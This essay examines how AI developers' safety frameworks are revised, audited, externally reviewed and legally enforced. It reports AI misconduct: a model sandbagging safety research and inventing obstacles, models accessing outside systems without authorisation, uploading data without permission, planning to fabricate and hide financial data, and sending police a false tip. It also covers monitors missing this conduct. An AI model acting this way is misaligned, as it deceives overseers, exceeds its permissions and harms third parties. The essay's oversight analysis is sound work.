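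Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are weaker. Neither covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are similarly advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't have to stop in that case, but if it relies on the comparison with competitors, it has to publish its reasoning and get the approval of its board and trust. It clarified in a later update that it can still pause whenever it wants.

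Outsiders will therefore find it harder to interpret a decision to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. That may have been true. Under the old policy, outsiders could test such a claim against a promise to stop, but now it is mostly a judgment about risk that they can accept or reject.

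Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also argued for revising the policy because it had created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If crossing a threshold means that everyone must stop work, the people who run the tests know which result their colleagues want. Anthropic's own statements show that such pressure could have affected its decisions. Two weeks before the revision, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. That doesn't mean anyone skewed the result, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

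Removing the automatic pause should make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. Letting people outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold was another way to relieve the pressure. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. It must now obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers comment on the report, but they don't decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

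Critics object mainly to the loss of the promise to pause. One argued in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that if the company had meant to pause only when others adopted equivalent policies, it could have said so from the start. Anthropic says in the policy that it always intended the document to change. Both can be true, but together they mean that the old commitment was worth less than it appeared, because the company could withdraw it before keeping it required a sacrifice.

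The critics seem right that this was a serious weakening, even if Anthropic is right about the collective action problem. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and allowed the board and trust to lift it after naming the competitor that made pausing dangerous. That would be closer to OpenAI's clause on rival releases. In place of the lost promise, the new policy provides more information about risks and sets public safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Those goals could improve daily work by giving teams something specific to finish, but Anthropic does not describe them as hard commitments.

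### Counting weakened commitments

In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a third-party review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI fit that finding, except that both companies made their largest changes openly, publishing the new texts with a list of what was different.

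A count of weakened commitments also has to be read alongside the company's other changes. OpenAI gave up its emphasis on safety drills in 2025, saying that continuous testing of its safeguards was more durable. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped sharing complete Risk Reports with all regular staff and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees. But in April Anthropic had given its trust the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers, and Google DeepMind had raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. Losing a promise to stop matters more than several improvements in reporting, so a reviewer needs to weigh each change by what the company would have done differently under the old wording.

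It also matters who approves the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides, so the people who want to release a model can also rewrite the condition it has to meet. A simple protection would be to apply a looser rule only to models whose testing starts after the change. This would prevent a company from loosening a rule just to release its current model, and a company that changed the rule because of something it had learned from experience would lose little by waiting for the next model.

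## Checking whether a framework is followed

If someone asks the security team at the coding-assistant company whether it ran the ransomware test on every version, the team will probably say yes and may well believe it. A useful check compares that answer with records the team doesn't control.

### Teams, risk staff and auditors

Banks and insurers often divide this work according to the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. Operational teams manage the risks of their own work. A separate risk function sets standards for them and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board so that the people it criticises can't suppress its findings.

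At the coding-assistant company, the head of security testing would run the ransomware test and be responsible for the result. A risk officer would keep a list of exceptions and object when the team cut the number of attempts. An auditor would check whether the tests took place and whether the risk officer noticed when they didn't. The risk officer can't do the auditor's job, because someone who has approved five shortened tests in a row is badly placed to judge whether those approvals were right.

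Some frontier developers have parts of this arrangement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of what a risk function does. At Anthropic, the internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, and METR saw an unredacted draft of that review. Such second opinions are part of internal audit, but an audit function also needs a direct line to the board, which few companies publicly promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for the role of internal audit in their published frameworks.

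### An audit of the ransomware test

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether the coding-assistant company met one requirement over the past year. Before customers received a new version, the security team had to finish 3,000 attempts to get ransomware from it, and the head of security testing had to approve the result. (The figures are again invented.)

The auditor first establishes which wording of the framework applied on each date, since a release in March must meet the March text. Next the auditor takes a list of releases from the deployment system, which records what customers received. The deployment system lists 60 versions and the security team lists 57, so three versions need an explanation.

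Checking the other 57 in detail would take weeks, so the auditor draws a random sample. If six of the 57 broke the rule, a sample of 10 would miss all six about 30% of the time, but a sample of 25 would miss them only about 2.5% of the time. The auditor chooses 25 and doesn't let the team pick them.

For each version, the auditor compares the dates, the number of attempts and the approval with the text. The auditor also compares the hash of the tested version with the hash of the released one. Five of the 25 might look like this:

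| Version | Test finished | Approved | Released | Attempts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | March 3 | March 4 | March 5 | 3,000 | Met the requirement |
| 4.4 | April 9 | April 10 | April 8 | 3,000 | Released before the test ended |
| 4.7 | May 12 | May 13 | May 14 | 2,400 | Too few attempts |
| 5.0 | July 6 | July 7 | July 8 | 3,000 | Tested and released versions differ |
| 5.2 | August 20 | No record | August 22 | 3,000 | No approval |

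Some of these exceptions may have innocent explanations. The team might have corrected a spelling mistake in version 5.0 after the test, or the head of security testing might have approved version 5.2 by phone. The auditor asks about the exceptions before writing the report, and records each one with its cause, its possible effect on customers, who will fix it, and by when. If these four are the only exceptions in the sample, there are probably about nine among the 57. The auditor returns a few months later to check whether the fixes were made.

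An audit like this can find a policy–practice gap but not a means–ends gap. To look for a means–ends gap, the auditor could hire a specialist to attack the live product without warning the team.

### Lapses that companies found themselves

An incomplete list also weakened one of Anthropic's own checks. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. To find the incidents, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

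That belief was wrong for some tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff collecting material for METR found more transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The second search is much better evidence than the first, though it could still have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook.

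The models had also run without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, as is usual in such tests. This is acceptable only if the test environment is isolated, and the misconfiguration had removed that isolation.

Anthropic disclosed a longer-lasting failure in its August *Risk Report* (2026). One of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it disclosed the gap alongside a worse rating for the risk that its models help people make known chemical or biological weapons. A company could catch this kind of failure much sooner by sending its live product a few forbidden requests every day and alerting someone if one gets through.

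*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists further disclosures from the same document, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions and that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. Anthropic has disclosed lapses since the first years of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

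A safeguard can also be running and still miss the problem, in which case an auditor who checked only whether it was running would record a pass. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on safety research, for instance by abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In a coding evaluation, the model completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the researchers presented the task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matching task as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment in most of the sessions where staff had noticed it, according to the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

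### What incident reports can and can't measure

Both companies now publish incidents more regularly. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released six reports and promised to disclose such cases systematically, even when they cause no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In one, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so it could cite the file. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user.

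Anthropic published its own collection in October. During one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which their system treated as spam. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm its controls work.

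The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because the company that looks hardest will find the most. OpenAI warned that its six reports did not show how often such behavior happens. Companies could make their reports more informative by stating how many sessions they checked and who found each incident. For example, if staff found 20 incidents without help from the monitors, and the monitors had separately flagged 12 of them, the monitors would catch an estimated 60% of incidents of that kind (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%). This estimate assumes that the incidents staff find are typical, but incidents that are hard for monitors to notice may also be hard for people.

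### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done several external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, with different amounts of access. Its October 2026 review covered the misalignment section of the August report, and METR's researchers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

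METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But METR based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report, including its appendix on monitoring and its limitations, would therefore have been too optimistic.

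In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that is hard to spot from a published summary. METR also objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

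The November review was the most thorough. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress, and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based that judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

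Outsiders can't check some of METR's work. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot", for commercial reasons and to avoid helping others speed up. But METR won the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. This is a sensible compromise because readers can at least tell which conclusions they can't verify.

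Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

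METR has published criticism, which suggests it isn't simply protecting Anthropic. The objection that reviewers lack authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer who finds a broken rule can't order the company to fix it and may not be able to publish the details.

Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposals for regulation rely on certified assessors who do not yet exist. Both problems mainly affect judgments about how dangerous a model is. Outside auditors could already check whether a company ran a promised test before a release, and whether the right person approved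 it, because they would need only access to the company's records.

### Grades based on documents

Most outsiders have no such access and can grade only what companies publish. For the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frontier safety frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas and supported each of the 780 scores with a quote and a reason, so readers can check them.

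Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%. The gap between the median and the combined score was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and the combined score was 75%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, while the median score was zero.

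As the study notes, these scores measure only whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether anyone keeps it. A company can score well for a monitoring commitment while its monitor is broken, as a classifier at top-ranked Anthropic was for eleven months. Likewise, a company with an excellent audit team would get zero for internal audit if its framework never mentioned the team. The scores are most useful for finding weak wording, such as a promise to "consider" a pause.

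The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their frameworks and other safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition gave no company an overall grade above C+. The graders depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a company can improve its grade by answering a questionnaire more fully, without changing how it tests its models.

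### What the law adds

A promise in a voluntary framework becomes more serious when breaking it is illegal. The main laws work in similar ways but are at different stages.

| | Duty | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
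| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must carry out their framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and record any departures from it at least once a year | The European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying AI Act | Published in July 2025, with the Commission's power to fine in force since August 2, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

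Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. The duty to record departures is especially useful because it makes each company look for its own exceptions, as the auditor did with the 25 versions. The state laws may not last in their present form. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

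Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, even under SB 53. A promise to test "as appropriate" would be especially hard to enforce.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model couldn't. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity, and the Midas Project said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have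 clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026).

The September allegation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May. It covers four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and describes three tiers for judging how dangerous a model is. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's published assessments followed the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control.

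OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet the legal requirements. No official finding on the allegation is publicly known.

The wording gives OpenAI some room to defend itself. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and defines no levels for harmful manipulation. It may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But it commits to reviewing the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An auditor could settle that part of the dispute by asking for the Astra review and checking whether it predates the release. The safety documents and the act should be enough to answer the separate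 question of whether the law required OpenAI to publish the result.

Even if the Midas Project is right, the penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of the yearly revenue at which SB 53 starts to treat a developer as large. The publicity may be a stronger incentive.

### Vaguer promises and paper compliance

Critics of enforcement argue that it encourages companies to promise less, because their lawyers will want to remove any deadline that could lead to a fine. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are".

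OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions partly fit this prediction. OpenAI's February dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, and three months later the company named a different and in places more cautious document as its framework under California law. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei has defended it as necessary for flexibility. Having two documents isn't necessarily evasive, since a company may want to try stricter rules without risking a fine whenever one proves unworkable. But employees and customers may then assume that the state can enforce the stricter document.

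Enforcement can't explain all the vagueness, though. The frameworks that SaferAI graded in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, were already full of phrases such as "may consider". A legal duty with no minimum content could make the vagueness worse, so lawmakers would do better to specify some of the content, for example by requiring every developer to state which tests it will run before a release, what result would stop the release, and who decides. Companies would still choose the tests, but they could no longer avoid a violation by promising nothing specific.

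It is harder to prevent paper compliance, in which staff produce the required records without doing the work properly. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, argues that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to a company's culture. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson recalls never meeting a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mowshowitz adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way. They are probably right that audits can't create a good culture. But an auditor who repeats a few of the 3,000 attempts, or attacks the product unannounced, will expose a team that only fills in forms, which gives teams less reason to substitute forms for the work.

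Penalties could also discourage companies from making the disclosures that have provided much of the evidence about lapses. A company that admits to an eleven-month gap may be giving the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. US aviation regulators faced a similar problem. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to a confidential NASA system within ten days and there was no accident or crime. Lawmakers could likewise reduce the fine when an AI company finds a lapse, reports it promptly and fixes it, and keep the full fine for lapses the company hid.
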